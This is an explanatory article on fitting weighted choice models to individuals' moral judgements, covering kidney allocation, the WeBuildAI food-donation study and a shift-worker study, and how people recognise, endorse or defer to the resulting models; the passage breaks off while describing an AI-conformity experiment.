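# How people judge algorithmic models fitted to their own moral choices

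## How a model is fitted to a person's choices, and what endorsing it can mean

Preference elicitation means asking people to make choices and inferring from their answers how much each consideration matters to them. Economists have long used it to value goods and services. Computer scientists now also apply it to moral questions, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. An algorithm fits a small mathematical model to one person's answers, and the model predicts what that person would choose in cases they never saw. These predictions can serve as advice to the person, or stand in for their answers when an organisation combines many people's views.

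One reason to fit such models is to let people shape an algorithm without writing code. An organisation can interview its staff and clients, but a developer must then turn what they said into a program, and may do it badly. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, present fitted models as a way for people who know nothing about algorithms to specify directly how one should behave. The other reason is that stakeholders don't have time to discuss every decision, because each dispatcher at the charity in the study had to place more than 100 food donations on a busy day.

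Three settings recur in this research. In food donation, the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue must choose which pantry or shelter receives each load of surplus food. Its donors, recipients, volunteers and staff built models, and a points-based voting method called the Borda rule combined the models' rankings. In shift scheduling, Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, had 25 shift workers build models of which schedules they would like and which colleague ought to get a shift. In kidney allocation, members of the public decide which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney.

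### Features, weights and utility

The usual question is a pairwise comparison: it shows two options and asks the person to choose one. Each option appears as a list of features, that is, measured properties the model may use, such as travel time or years on a waiting list. The model attaches to every feature a weight, a number for how much that feature counts for or against an option. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results gives the option's utility:

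u(x) = β·x = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here x is the list of feature values and β is the list of weights. A model is learned if an algorithm estimates the weights from a person's choices, and explicit-rule if the person writes the scores down directly.

Suppose Ruth has answered a series of questions about which of two patients should get a kidney, and the patients differ in how many dependents they have and how many years of life the transplant would add. Her weights are 0.8 per dependent and 0.1 per life year. Patient A has 2 dependents and would gain 10 years, so A's utility is 1.6 + 1.0 = 2.6. Patient B has no dependents and would gain 20 years, so B's utility is 2.0, which is 0.6 lower than A's. The ratio of the weights means that one dependent counts for as much as eight years of life.

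A linear formula like this one assumes that a third dependent adds as much as the first, and that life years count the same whether or not the patient has a family. Many people do not reason that way. Researchers accept these assumptions largely because they reduce the number of questions each person has to answer. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) proved that if one assumes only that more of a good thing is never worse, the comparisons needed to find the best option can grow exponentially with the number of features. Their procedure needed about 40 questions per person for a linear formula with six features.

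### From utility to a choice

Ruth will not pick A every time, even if her weights are exactly right, because she may be tired or something about B may draw her attention. Choice models represent this by adding random noise to each option's utility and assuming that the person picks the option with the higher total. The two standard models differ in the distribution of the noise.

The Thurstone-Mosteller model uses normal, bell-curve noise. The chance of choosing A over B is then

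P(A over B) = Φ(β·(x_A − x_B)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The Bradley-Terry model, which in this linear form is the same thing as logistic regression, uses noise whose differences follow a logistic curve:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β·(x_A − x_B))).

In the logistic model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A equals the difference in utility. For Ruth the difference is 0.6, so the model gives A a chance of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)), or 65%. The same difference gives 73% under Thurstone-Mosteller, mostly because the two models scale utility differently. The logistic noise is wider, so fitting both models to the same answers would give larger weights in the logistic model but similar predictions. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as one formula, σ(w·(x₁ −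 x₂)), with a different S-shaped curve for σ in each case.

The size of the weights matters as well as their ratio, because larger weights describe someone who applies their priorities more consistently. If both of Ruth's weights doubled, a dependent would still be worth eight years and A would still have the higher utility, but the utility difference would be 1.2 and the chance of choosing A would be 77%.

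### How an answer moves the weights

Fitting runs this reasoning backwards. The algorithm looks for the weights under which the answers the person actually gave were most probable, a method that statisticians call maximum likelihood. For both choice models the search has no false summits, so small uphill steps lead to the best fit. In the logistic model, one step on one answer changes each weight by

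step size × (answer − predicted chance of A) × (A's feature value − B's feature value),

where the answer is 1 for A and 0 for B. Suppose Ruth, against the prediction, picks B. With a step size of 0.005 the weights move as follows, with the unsurprising answer for comparison.

| | Weight per dependent | Weight per life year | Chance of A if asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.800 | 0.100 | 65% |
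| After she picks A | 0.804 | 0.082 | 69% |
| After she picks B | 0.794 | 0.132 | 57% |

The surprising answer moves the weights nearly twice as far as the expected one. Afterwards, a dependent counts as much as six life years instead of eight. Almost all of the change is in the weight on life years, because the patients differ by ten life years but only two dependents. This imbalance depends partly on the units of measurement, which is one reason to rescale features to a common range before fitting. In a full fit, the algorithm fits all the answers together, so one surprising answer among forty usually matters less than it does here.

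The arithmetic is the same whether Ruth misread the screen, changed her mind about families, or had a reason that no feature records.

### Testing on choices the model has not seen

Researchers fit a model to some of a person's answers and test it on the rest, because a model with enough adjustable weights can reproduce the person's slips as well as their convictions in the answers it was fitted to. The model's predictive accuracy is the share of held-out choices it predicts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

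Predictive accuracy varies a good deal by task. Cousins and colleagues held back 30% of each person's kidney choices, fitted logistic models to the rest, and repeated this with 20 different splits. On average, the models correctly predicted 90% of the held-back choices for 15 people in one dataset and 89% for 40 people in another. In the scheduling study, Lee and colleagues got 84% accuracy for the workers' judgements about who should receive a shift, but only 56% for their preferences among schedules, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

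In the 2026 heart-transplant study, Zilberstein and colleagues asked 26 people to compare the overall results of allocation policies, such as survival rates and travel distances, instead of individual patients. On ten new questions per person, the linear models fitted to their answers predicted 75.8% of choices correctly, or 80% excluding questions that people had marked as too close to call. Most errors were on pairs that the model scored as nearly equal. For the 13 people who had also explained their answers in writing, language models given those explanations did no better than the linear models.

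Ten questions are a weak test of how well a model predicts one person's choices, because coin flips would get eight or more right about one time in eighteen. Fifty questions are better, but an observed accuracy of 80% still has a margin of error of roughly eleven percentage points either way.

People's inconsistency also limits how accurately a model can predict their choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave more than 400 people the same six kidney comparisons over three to five sessions, mixed in with many others that did not repeat. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the patients' advantages were evenly split. A fixed set of weights cannot match every choice of someone who answers the same question differently at different times, so for some people 90% accuracy may be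 close to the best possible.

### Early work: models without an audience

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) was the first large attempt to learn voters' models from moral dilemmas, and it went directly from fitting the models to making decisions with them. Its data were 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million people on Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Noothigattu and colleagues fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model with 23 features to each person's choices, then averaged everyone's weights into a single set that a car could apply in a split second.

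Averaging the individual models into one rarely changed the group's choice. The averaged model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten. These figures don't measure how accurate the individual models were. Each person had given about 14 answers, which Noothigattu and colleagues granted might be too few. In their simulations with invented voters and ten features, 30 answers per voter were enough to recover the right group choice 84.3% of the time, and 100 answers raised that to 92.4%. With twenty features, the rate for 30 answers was only 74.6%.

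Their method collected answers, fitted a model to each person's answers, averaged the models, and used the average to make decisions. It did not show people the models fitted to them. People who see their own models can form more than one kind of opinion about them.

### Five attitudes to one model

An interviewer might show Ruth her two weights, the model's score on held-out questions, and the decisions it is used for. She may recognise the model as her view, approve of it as a standard, trust it to predict her choices, find the process fair, or accept the decisions. Studies often record several of these responses under one word, such as "trust".

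Recognition is Ruth's judgement that the model represents her view. She might look at the 0.8 and agree that she kept choosing the parents. Model endorsement is approval of the model as a statement of how such choices should be made. Ruth may notice that the 0.8 puts a patient with two children ahead of a childless patient who would gain 15 more years, and decide that this is wrong. She then recognises the model but rejects it as a standard. She could also endorse a model she does not recognise. If she were shown a stranger's model that gives dependents no weight, she could say that it is nothing like how she chose, but is how she should have chosen.

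Interview questions can blur the distinction between a person's habits and their principles. In the food-donation study, Lee and colleagues asked people which of two models best represented their thinking, and a person could answer based on either one.

Trust in the model as a predictor depends on its record. If it matched 45 of 50 fresh answers, Ruth has good reason to expect it to match the next one, even if she doesn't recognise the weights as her own. She may consider only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. Between A and B, her rule and the model both count dependents in A's favour. But if two patients have equal life years, and one has three dependents while the other has one, her rule gives a tie while the model gives the patient with three an 83% chance of being chosen. If few test questions include such cases, the model can score well without the test revealing this mismatch.

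*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reserves the term "intrinsic trust" for cases where the user understands how the model actually reasons and finds that this fits their own idea of good reasoning. A high accuracy score alone is not enough for this kind of trust. The shift workers seem to have applied a similar standard, since Lee and colleagues noticed that they paid more attention to the model's weights than to its accuracy figure.

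Procedural fairness is the fairness of how a decision is made, regardless of its result. Ruth could think it fair that everyone answered the same questions and that every model counted equally, and still think her own model represents her poorly. She could also think her model represents her perfectly but the process is unfair, because the hospital chose the features and left out time on the waiting list. Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an authority or rule has the right to decide. It differs from procedural fairness because a body that nobody authorised can still run a fair procedure.

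Decision endorsement covers both Ruth's approval of a particular decision and her willingness to let models decide at all. Suppose two other people each have weights of 0.4 per dependent and 0.1 per life year. Their models score A at 1.8 and B at 2.0, so with one vote per model, B gets the kidney by two votes to one. Ruth may approve of her model and consider the vote fair but still object to the outcome. People can also have mixed views about letting models decide at all. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about kidney allocation. Thirteen saw AI as potentially useful and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight, so at least ten held both views.

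People's behaviour is weak evidence that they endorse a model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, which shows in whether someone takes a system's advice in a given case. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. If the model recommends A and Ruth clicks "accept", she may already have intended to choose A.

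## The food-donation study: choosing between a learned model and one's own rules

In Lee and colleagues' WeBuildAI study at 412 Food Rescue, most participants built two models of who should get a donation, one learned from their choices and one made of rules they specified. Fifteen people then compared their two models and said which better represented their thinking. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rules.

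Dispatchers placed every donation by hand and, without anyone planning it, a fifth of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. In 2017, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo reported in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services* that food often went to organisations the coordinator happened to remember or that were known to answer the phone. Sending more food to poorer neighbourhoods could mean longer drives for volunteers, since donors tend to be in wealthier areas. The staff did not know how to weigh the needs of poorer neighbourhoods against the longer drives, and they hoped to use the models to decide.

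### Who took part, and who stayed

The charity emailed its contacts, and the researchers enrolled people roughly in the order they replied, while checking that their experience with the charity varied. The 23 participants were six donors, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and all three staff members who oversaw the matching of donations. A couple who answered together counted as one volunteer. All but one person were white. Of the 16 who filled in a demographic survey, 14 had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers paid participants $10 an hour.

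The people who eat the food did not help build the models. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients seldom know where a pantry's food comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. Kahng (2021), a co-author, lists their absence among the study's limitations in the doctoral thesis *Computational Perspectives on Democracy*.

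Eight of the 23 participants left before the comparison of models because their schedules or jobs had changed. They were four of the six donors, three people from recipient organisations and one volunteer. All the staff stayed. The 15 verdicts therefore include only two from donors.

Learned models fitted to the leavers' answers averaged 82% accuracy on held-back questions, so these people don't seem to have been harder to model than the rest. They might have liked their models less, though, since people who give four or five sessions to a project over a year probably have a higher opinion of it than people who drop out, even those who leave for a new job. The final algorithm still combined the votes of all 23 models, and about a third of those models belonged to people who had never compared theirs with an alternative.

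### Two ways of building a model

Each question described two possible recipients by eight features: travel time from the donor, number of clients, the neighbourhood's access to fresh food, its median income, its poverty rate, weeks since the last donation, donations received in the past three months, and whether the food was a common type such as bread or a rarer one such as meat. Lee and colleagues chose the features with reliable data that people had mentioned most often in the 2017 interviews. They left out an organisation's type and address, which can suggest the race, gender or age of its clients.

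In the first, one-hour session, each person answered 40 to 50 questions while thinking aloud. For each question, a web application randomly generated two recipients and the person chose between them. The researchers then fitted a linear Thurstone-Mosteller model to the answers. People who cared about the type of food got two models, one for common and one for uncommon donations. This roughly halved the data behind each model, but the predictions improved.

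In the second session, people set the rules themselves. Using printed cards for the features, each person decided how many points a recipient should earn for each one, and the recipient with the most points would get the food. The instructions used scores from 0 to 30 as examples, but people could use any range. They tried their rules on three to five comparisons and adjusted the scores if they disliked the result. Two people came back for another half hour to make changes.

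Because writing rules could change a person's mind, the researchers let people retrain the learned model afterwards. Thirteen did so, answering another 50 to 100 questions. This process was based on reflective equilibrium, a method from moral philosophy in which a person adjusts their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. In the first comparisons, one volunteer, V1, sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing the rules, V1 decided that size should not matter, and then used the new comparisons to check whether that held up in practice.

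The learned model and the rules were therefore not independent descriptions of a person. Someone who had just written down a policy presumably had it in mind while answering 100 more questions, and the retrained model would have reflected some of it.

### Model X and Model Y

Before the third session, the researchers asked each person to answer the same 50 new comparisons, and all but one are known to have done so. The researchers drew both of a person's models as graphs showing how the score changed with each feature, scaled them to the same maximum, and labelled them "Model X" and "Model Y". They introduced both as the person's own work. Over 60 to 90 minutes, a researcher explained the graphs, showed the agreement scores, and went through every new question on which the models disagreed with each other or with the person's answer. For each of these questions, the researcher worked out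 on paper how each model had scored the two recipients. The researcher revealed which model was which only after the person had chosen.

Volunteers may have been able to tell which model was which despite the labels. Written rules tended to be step functions. For example, if a volunteer gives 20 points to any trip under 20 minutes and 5 points to anything longer, a 19-minute trip beats a 21-minute trip by 15 points, while trips of 21 and 50 minutes tie. A linear learned model cannot have steps, because each extra minute changes the score by the same amount. A person who had spent an hour deciding where the steps should go had a good chance of spotting them on a graph. Lee and colleagues do not report asking anyone to guess.

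### Did people choose the more accurate model?

For 14 of the 15 people, Lee and colleagues reported how often each model matched the 50 new answers. The fifteenth, a staff member called F1, chose the learned model but did not complete the extra questions. The letters in the table stand for donors (D), food-rescue staff (F), recipient organisations (R) and volunteers (V).

| Participant | Learned model | Explicit-rule model | Learned model's lead, in questions out of 50 |
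|---|---|---|---|
| D2 | 86% | 68% | 9 |
| D4 | 78% | 68% | 5 |
| F2 | 92% | 68% | 12 |
| F3 | 92% | 86% | 3 |
| R1 | 90% | 80% | 5 |
| R2 | 90% | 76% | 7 |
| R3 | 78% | 70% | 4 |
| R5 | 94% | 92% | 1 |
| R7 | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| V1 | 90% | 76% | 7 |
| V3 | 92% | 82% | 5 |
| V4 | 78% | 82% | −2 |
| V5 | 56% | 80% | −12 |
| V6 | 68% | 88% | −10 |
| Mean | 83% | 78% | 2.4 |

The learned model did better for ten people and the rules for three, with one tie. The learned model's average lead was about five percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, so it could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues decline to make any general claim about which kind of model is more accurate. The results are also weaker than those in an early report on the same project, where Noothigattu and colleagues put accuracy at roughly 90% for voters who had answered as many as 100 questions.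 On the new questions, half of the 14 learned models reached 90%, but V5's model did little better than guessing.

V5's learned model scored low even though her written rules matched 40 of the same 50 answers. She was answering fairly consistently by then, so the fault must lie in the answers used for fitting or in the straight-line formula. Lee and colleagues noticed that learned models tended to be inaccurate for people who said they had applied their rules inconsistently. They offer this as an anecdote and do not say whether V5 was one of those people.

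Among the 14 people in the table, nine chose the learned model and five chose their own rules. The rules were more accurate for only three people and tied with the learned model for a fourth, R7, so at least one person must have chosen the less accurate model. R2, who ran a shelter and food pantry, chose the rules even though the learned model was more accurate by seven questions. If R7 chose the rules, R2 could be the only exception, but the totals are also consistent with several more. For eight of the 14, the two models were within five questions of each other, which is too close for accuracy to be much of a guide.

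The test favored the learned model. It scored both models on how well they reproduced answers to pairwise comparisons, which the learned model had been fitted to do, and most people had retrained their learned model after writing the rules. The session then showed each person every mismatch. Whenever the two models disagreed, one of them had to contradict the person's recent answer, because each question had only two possible answers. R5 would have seen between four and seven such cases, and V5 between 22 and 32. Someone who then chose the more accurate model may have valued accuracy itself, or may just have been reluctant to contradict what they had said a few days before.

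### The reasons people gave

Everyone but R2 chose mainly by how closely each model matched their beliefs. Many who chose the learned model had built it last, so, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, it reflected the participants' thinking at the time. Others found its balance of features more nuanced, and some preferred its smooth lines to the steps in their own rules.

It is hard to say how much of the 10-to-5 result comes from recency. The learned model was usually the newer one, because 13 people had retrained theirs and nobody wrote new rules afterward. But recency cannot have decided every choice. At most three of the 15 had not retrained, so at least two of the five who chose their rules picked the older model. The 10-to-5 split is also weak evidence of a general preference, because 15 coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven about 30% of the time.

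Four of the five who preferred their own rules said the rules were better at weighing what mattered to them and screening out what did not. The learned model had learned a pattern they disagreed with. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that gives an organisation more weight the larger it is.

That complaint has two possible sources, which call for different responses. The person may have been favouring large organisations without meaning to, so the model has captured a habit they reject on reflection. Or the formula may have been unable to express their view. Kahng reports that several participants preferred mid-sized organisations to very small or very large ones, because one carload of food suited them. A linear model cannot represent this preference. Its score for size can only rise or fall as the number of clients grows, so an organisation with 350 clients can never score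 higher than both one with 100 and one with 900, whatever the weight. A written rule can give 10 points to the middle range and 3 to sizes on either side.

The researchers knew about the problem and tried curved formulas, decision trees and a small neural network, among other methods. The curves matched the shape of people's preferences better, but overall accuracy fell slightly because there were too few answers per person to fit the extra weights. The learned model that predicted best could therefore still be wrong about how a person felt about size, and showing it as a graph made the error easy to see.

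### R2: policy should come from principles

R2 chose his own rules even though they matched 38 of his 50 new answers and the learned model matched 45. He trusted the reflective process of writing the rules, but not his answers to the comparisons or any model built from those answers. He thought a policy should start from defined principles, and that one should then follow the rule and accept its outcomes instead of deciding case by case.

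For someone who thinks this way, predictive accuracy is the wrong measure. R2's rules clashed with 12 of his own answers. The scoring counts these as errors in the rules, but by R2's standard they would be occasions when he had strayed from his policy. A higher score for the learned model would only show that it reproduces those departures. He endorsed the rules while knowing that they described his actual choices less accurately than the model did.

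His explanation concerns where each model came from, which the researchers disclosed only after he had chosen. Either he had already recognised his own scores in the graphs, which would not have been difficult and would mean the comparison was not fully blind, or he came up with this reason afterwards, in the closing interview.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) takes up the same unease about pairwise comparisons. It uses a formal model of a person with several priorities to examine why being forced to choose between two options can feel as if it leaves out important parts of one's values, even though standard choice models justify the practice. The paper suggests that a person's priorities could be learned explicitly, as considerations the person can recognise and revise. Such a model might have suited R2, who could have corrected errors that his answers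 had introduced. It would also have been partly learned and partly written, which blurs the choice he faced in 2019 between a learned model and his own rules.

Participants had to pick one recipient every time, even if they barely cared which. Kahng makes a more modest suggestion, which is to let them say whether their preference is strong, weak or absent. He thinks this would make the task less tiring and the answers more consistent. It would deal with careless answers but not with R2's objection to deriving policy from cases at all.

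R2's choice is also open to criticism, because his rules had been tested on very few cases. People tried their scores on three to five comparisons, whereas the learned model was based on at least 40. Scores that look sensible for each feature can add up to odd decisions. For example, half a dozen minor advantages may together outweigh extreme poverty, even if the person who wrote the rules never intended that. The 50 new questions gave R2 a chance to find such cases. He saw 12 decisions in which his rules differed from his own answers and still preferred the rules, so his choice was at least informed.

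### F3: equity on paper, travel time in practice

F3 made allocation decisions for the charity. The rules she wrote favoured equity, with high scores for features such as income and poverty, but her answers to the comparisons gave more weight to travel time. She explained that the comparisons reminded her of the day-to-day operations of her job, while writing scores had made her think about ideal matches. She liked the rules as a way to push herself beyond her operational habits. But she chose the learned model, because in practice she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important.

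Like R2, she found a policy attractive but had given answers that departed from it. R2 took the departure as a reason to distrust his answers, while F3 took it as a sign that her rules described someone else's job, or at least an easier one. The researchers' question left room for either response, but F3 might have answered differently if they had asked which model the charity *ought* to follow.

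F3's two models differed less in their decisions than in their weights. The learned model missed 4 of her 50 answers and the rules missed 7, so the two models disagreed with each other on at most 11 questions. Many random pairs are easy because one recipient is both needier and closer, and any reasonable set of weights will pick it. The real task is harder because the charity's database held 380 eligible organisations. With so many candidates, a moderate change in the weight on travel time can change which ones reach the top of the list, even if it seldom reverses the choice in a random pair.

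### How the method affects the model

Lee and colleagues unexpectedly found that the method of asking seemed to influence what people said they valued, and F3 is the clearest case. Many participants found the comparisons emotional because the imaginary recipients made them think of real organisations. V1 called writing scores "robotic". R3, who worked at a food pantry, found scoring easier than the comparisons because it took the emotion out of the decision.

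Lee and colleagues explain this with construal level theory from psychology, which holds that people think about remote or abstract matters in terms of general principles, and about near and concrete ones in terms of practical detail. On this account, scoring "poverty" in the abstract brings out ideals, while choosing between a pantry 10 minutes away and a shelter 40 minutes away brings out feelings and constraints. They suggest only that writing rules may have promoted idealistic beliefs, and comparisons realistic ones.

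The study could not separate this effect from others. Everyone did the comparisons before writing the rules, so a difference between the two might come from an extra hour of thinking about the subject. F3 is also the only person whose two models Lee and colleagues contrast in this way. The comparisons closely resemble F3's daily work as a dispatcher, but a grocery manager or a volunteer driver has no such routine to draw on.

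Part of the contrast may come from the graphs. The web application left out improbable combinations, such as very high incomes alongside very high poverty, so the two features were correlated in the questions. A fitted model can divide the weight between correlated features more or less arbitrarily, so a person who cares a great deal about deprivation may see two middling lines beside one steep line for travel time. F3 explained her own reasoning convincingly, so this is probably not the full explanation in her case. For others, it would be a reason not to infer too much from a single line on the graph.

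If the effect is real, an organisation that collects its stakeholders' values could get different policies from the same people depending on whether it asks for rules or choices. Whoever picks the method would then influence the result without changing any weights directly. Lee and colleagues recommend matching the method to the task and telling people about the effect so that they can take it into account. One way to do this is to have people build both models and think through the difference, as F3 did.

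### How confident were people in their models?

Lee and colleagues conclude that participants built models they felt confident represented their beliefs. Some evidence besides the participants' choice of model supports this. Thirteen people volunteered for another 50 to 100 questions and two asked for extra time on their rules, which suggests that they wanted to get the models right. V6, a volunteer in her 20s, said it had taken her considerable effort to arrive at a model that captured her views.

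The choice between Model X and Model Y shows only which model a person preferred. Someone who found one model poor and the other worse would have answered in the same way as someone delighted with both. Lee and colleagues published no ratings of how well the chosen model fitted. Their evidence of confidence consists of remarks participants made while thinking aloud and in interviews. The team that built the system sorted these remarks into themes, and they concede that their own views might have affected this analysis.

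The comparison also did not include somebody else's model as a decoy. The researchers told people, correctly, that both models were their own creations, so the session could not have revealed whether someone would have accepted any sensible-looking graph described as theirs. This is a real possibility because the participants agreed on a good deal: every stakeholder group's average model ranked distance among its three most important features and favoured organisations in greater need. A stranger's model might have looked familiar to many of them, and might have predicted their answers respectably too. Lee and colleagues do not report how well one participant's model predicts another's choices, which would have shown how much of the 83% was specific to the individual.

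The claim of confidence can apply only to the 15 people who stayed, and Lee and colleagues ask readers not to treat their counts of opinions as a measure of how common those opinions are. They planned to put the system into use, study its long-term effects, and recruit a larger group that would include the clients of recipient organisations. When Procaccia, another co-author of the study, lectured on the project in *Social Choice and AI* (2026), all the results he presented still came from the 2019 paper. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), which used the study's dataset for simulations, reports that it is not public, so outside researchers cannot easily reanalyse the answers.

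## How people change their views after seeing what the model learned

In the food-donation study, people spent several sessions building two models before choosing between them. Shift workers in Lee and colleagues' 2021 study made a similar choice at the end of a single video call, which makes it easier to follow how people react when a model's weights contradict what they have just said.

The researchers recruited 25 workers through Reddit threads and Facebook advertisements. Eleven worked in fast food, and the average wage was $14.07 an hour. Each worker first rated how much each feature mattered. For schedules, the features included total weekly hours, preferred shift times, working only on weekdays, and working the same days each week. For choosing which colleague should get a shift, they included reliability, performance, seniority and several kinds of need, such as having received fewer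 hours than requested. The web tool dropped any feature the worker rated unimportant and built pairwise comparisons from the rest. On average, workers answered 28 comparisons about schedules and 34 about colleagues.

The tool then fitted a logistic model to the answers and displayed the learned weights beside the worker's own ratings. Workers also saw the model's accuracy and its ranking of five example options. They then chose whether the stated or learned weights better represented their preferences.

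Fifteen of the 25 workers chose their learned schedule model, although these models averaged only 55.6% accuracy. Twenty-one chose their learned model of fairness between colleagues, where accuracy averaged 84.0%. If all the workers had decided by coin toss, 15 or more would have chosen the learned model about one time in five, so the schedule result is little evidence of a general preference for learned weights. Coin tosses would produce 21 or more only about once in 2,000 tries.

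The schedule models' average accuracy was only 55.6%, so the learned weights were generally a poor guide to how workers had been choosing. Some individual models may have been accurate, but Lee and colleagues do not report whether the workers who chose learned weights were the ones whose models predicted well. Workers seem to have judged the weights mainly by whether they looked right. The tool gave no accuracy figure for the ratings workers had given at the start, so they could not check whether those ratings would have predicted their answers better.

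Lee and colleagues suspect the formula was too simple for schedules. For example, someone might want more hours only if they all fall on weekdays.

### What moved, and when

W19, a 40-year-old retail worker, first said she cared most about total hours and working the same number of days each week. In her learned model, working only on weekdays ranked first and total hours ranked second to last. She agreed with the model and said the exercise had shown her what was "actually important" to her. She planned to use this when talking to her manager.

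W9, who worked in fast food, looked at the schedules the model had ranked for him and said that one consideration was "more important to me now". W4, a retail worker, had thought that performance mattered a great deal in deciding who should get a shift, but she was starting to think that the number of hours a colleague had already received mattered slightly more.

Lee and colleagues also compared stated and learned weights across the group, focusing on workers who had chosen the learned model. In the schedule models, the two features about weekday and weekend work gained weight, while preferred shift times and regularity from week to week lost it. The weight on total hours hardly changed for many workers, which they attributed to firm preferences, because hours determine pay. In the fairness models, reliability and performance lost some weight but still ranked highest. Seniority and limited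 availability, meaning fewer hours because of outside circumstances such as childcare, also lost weight.

These average shifts measure the difference between rating features one at a time and choosing between whole options, the same difference that separated F3's rules from her answers in the food-donation study. Seeing the model did not cause the shifts, because the learned weights come from answers the workers gave before the tool displayed anything. Only the workers' reactions afterwards, such as W19's agreement, can count as responses to the model.

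Some of the shifts may not reflect a change of mind. Workers often compared colleagues by merit, then by need, and considered seniority or volunteering only when the colleagues still looked alike. Someone who follows that rule can truthfully call seniority fairly important, yet the model can learn a weight near zero for it because few comparisons need a tie-breaker. The fall in reliability and performance may also have a statistical explanation. Features that start near the top of a rating scale have little room to rise, so errors in estimating their weights will mostly pull the average down.

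### Discovering, forming or deferring

Lee and colleagues describe what happened to W19 as preference discovery. On this reading, she had cared most about her weekends all along, and the comparisons helped her notice. She might instead have formed the preference during the task, when she had to trade hours against weekends. Or she might have accepted the model's ranking because an algorithm had worked it out from data.

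If W19 discovered a preference, her first ratings were mistaken. If she formed one, the ratings were more like guesses, and different questions could have led her to a different view. If she deferred to the tool, her revised view depends on what it displayed, including its errors, and there would have been many because the schedule models were so inaccurate.

Lee and colleagues' own explanation fits the second reading at least as well as the first. They point out that shift workers have so little say over their schedules that they may never have had the chance to form preferences about them. W9's remark that something was more important to him "now" also seems to show a preference still forming, as does V1's change of mind about the size of organisations in the food-donation study.

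The three readings lead to different predictions, which an experiment could check.

| | Early and late answers in the task | Reaction to false weights | Ratings a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Reflect the same weights | Rejects them | Match the revised view |
| Formation | Differ at first, then settle | Rejects them once the view has settled | Match the revised view if it had settled |
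| Deference | Show no particular pattern | Accepts them | Match whatever the tool displayed, or slip back |

Researchers could show some workers their own weights, others invented weights, and a third group nothing. A week later, they could ask everyone for new ratings and comparisons. In the shift-worker study, everyone saw their own weights, correctly labeled, and gave importance ratings only once. Splitting the answers into early and late halves would not have helped much, because 14 comparisons are too few to estimate five or six weights.

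*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes an experiment that addresses part of the problem. Participants compare two preference profiles, both fitted to their own choices, and then rate predictions on pairs where the two models disagree. In one condition, the first profile uses dimensions found by a language model and the second uses random dimensions. Since both profiles come from the same source, a consistent preference for one would have to reflect its content rather than the algorithm's authority.

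### What happens when the feedback is false

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) tested deference by telling people what an AI had supposedly learned about their values in kidney allocation. They picked the message at random.

In the first of three studies, 91 people made ten choices between two patients. One patient always had no dependents and a life expectancy of 20 years, and the other had four dependents and a life expectancy of 1 to 19 years. Each person then read that, according to an AI model, they cared a lot about life expectancy, or else that they cared a lot about dependents. Afterwards they answered the same ten questions in a new order. Neither message had a detectable effect on their choices.

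Like the shift workers, these people saw the feedback after they had finished choosing, so the result counts against strong deference in W19's case, though it does not rule it out. Chan and colleagues suggest that the questions were simple enough for people to settle on an explicit rule, such as picking the parent if they would live at least eight years. Schedules are harder to reduce to a rule. The study also measured choices, not opinions, so someone could accept the message as a fair description of themselves and still choose as before.

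The second study put the message before the kidney questions. Its 322 participants first rated statements about other features, such as race, and most of them then read a randomly assigned message saying that they put either life expectancy or dependents first. Those who read that they put life expectancy first favoured the patient with the longer life expectancy in 56% of their choices, compared with 45% among those who read no message. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time, even on a one-sided test, so the evidence is weak. The message about dependents had no clear effect.

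Some participants had to say straight away whether they agreed with the verdict. Of the 67 people in this group who read that they put dependents first, 46 agreed. These 46 later favoured the longer-lived patient in 34% of their choices, compared with 81% for the 21 who disagreed. Chan and colleagues warn against reading much into this exploratory comparison. It does suggest that many people knew which feature they cared about more before they made any choices, and judged the verdict by that. But giving an answer may also have committed some of them to making choices that matched it.

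In the third study, with 369 people, the verdict came either from an AI or from "expert psychologists". Participants chose the patient with the longer life expectancy 40% of the time with no verdict, 45% when told that an AI had found they put life expectancy first, and 60% when told that psychologists had. Only the psychologists' verdict made a clear difference compared with no verdict. People were therefore willing to defer to a false account of their values, but in 2020 they deferred much less to an AI than to psychologists described as experts.

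### Conforming to an AI's moral opinion

AI has probably gained authority since then. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested 165 people in Russia on 18 dilemmas related to the trolley problem, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. A control group answered alone. Three other groups heard someone else's answers before giving their own, and on 12 of the dilemmas those answers went against the usual moral view. One group heard them from six actors posing as fellow participants on a video call. Another heard them from a supposed AI, actually recordings of a synthetic voice. The third heard the same kind of voice, but with a sentence or two of moral justification added.

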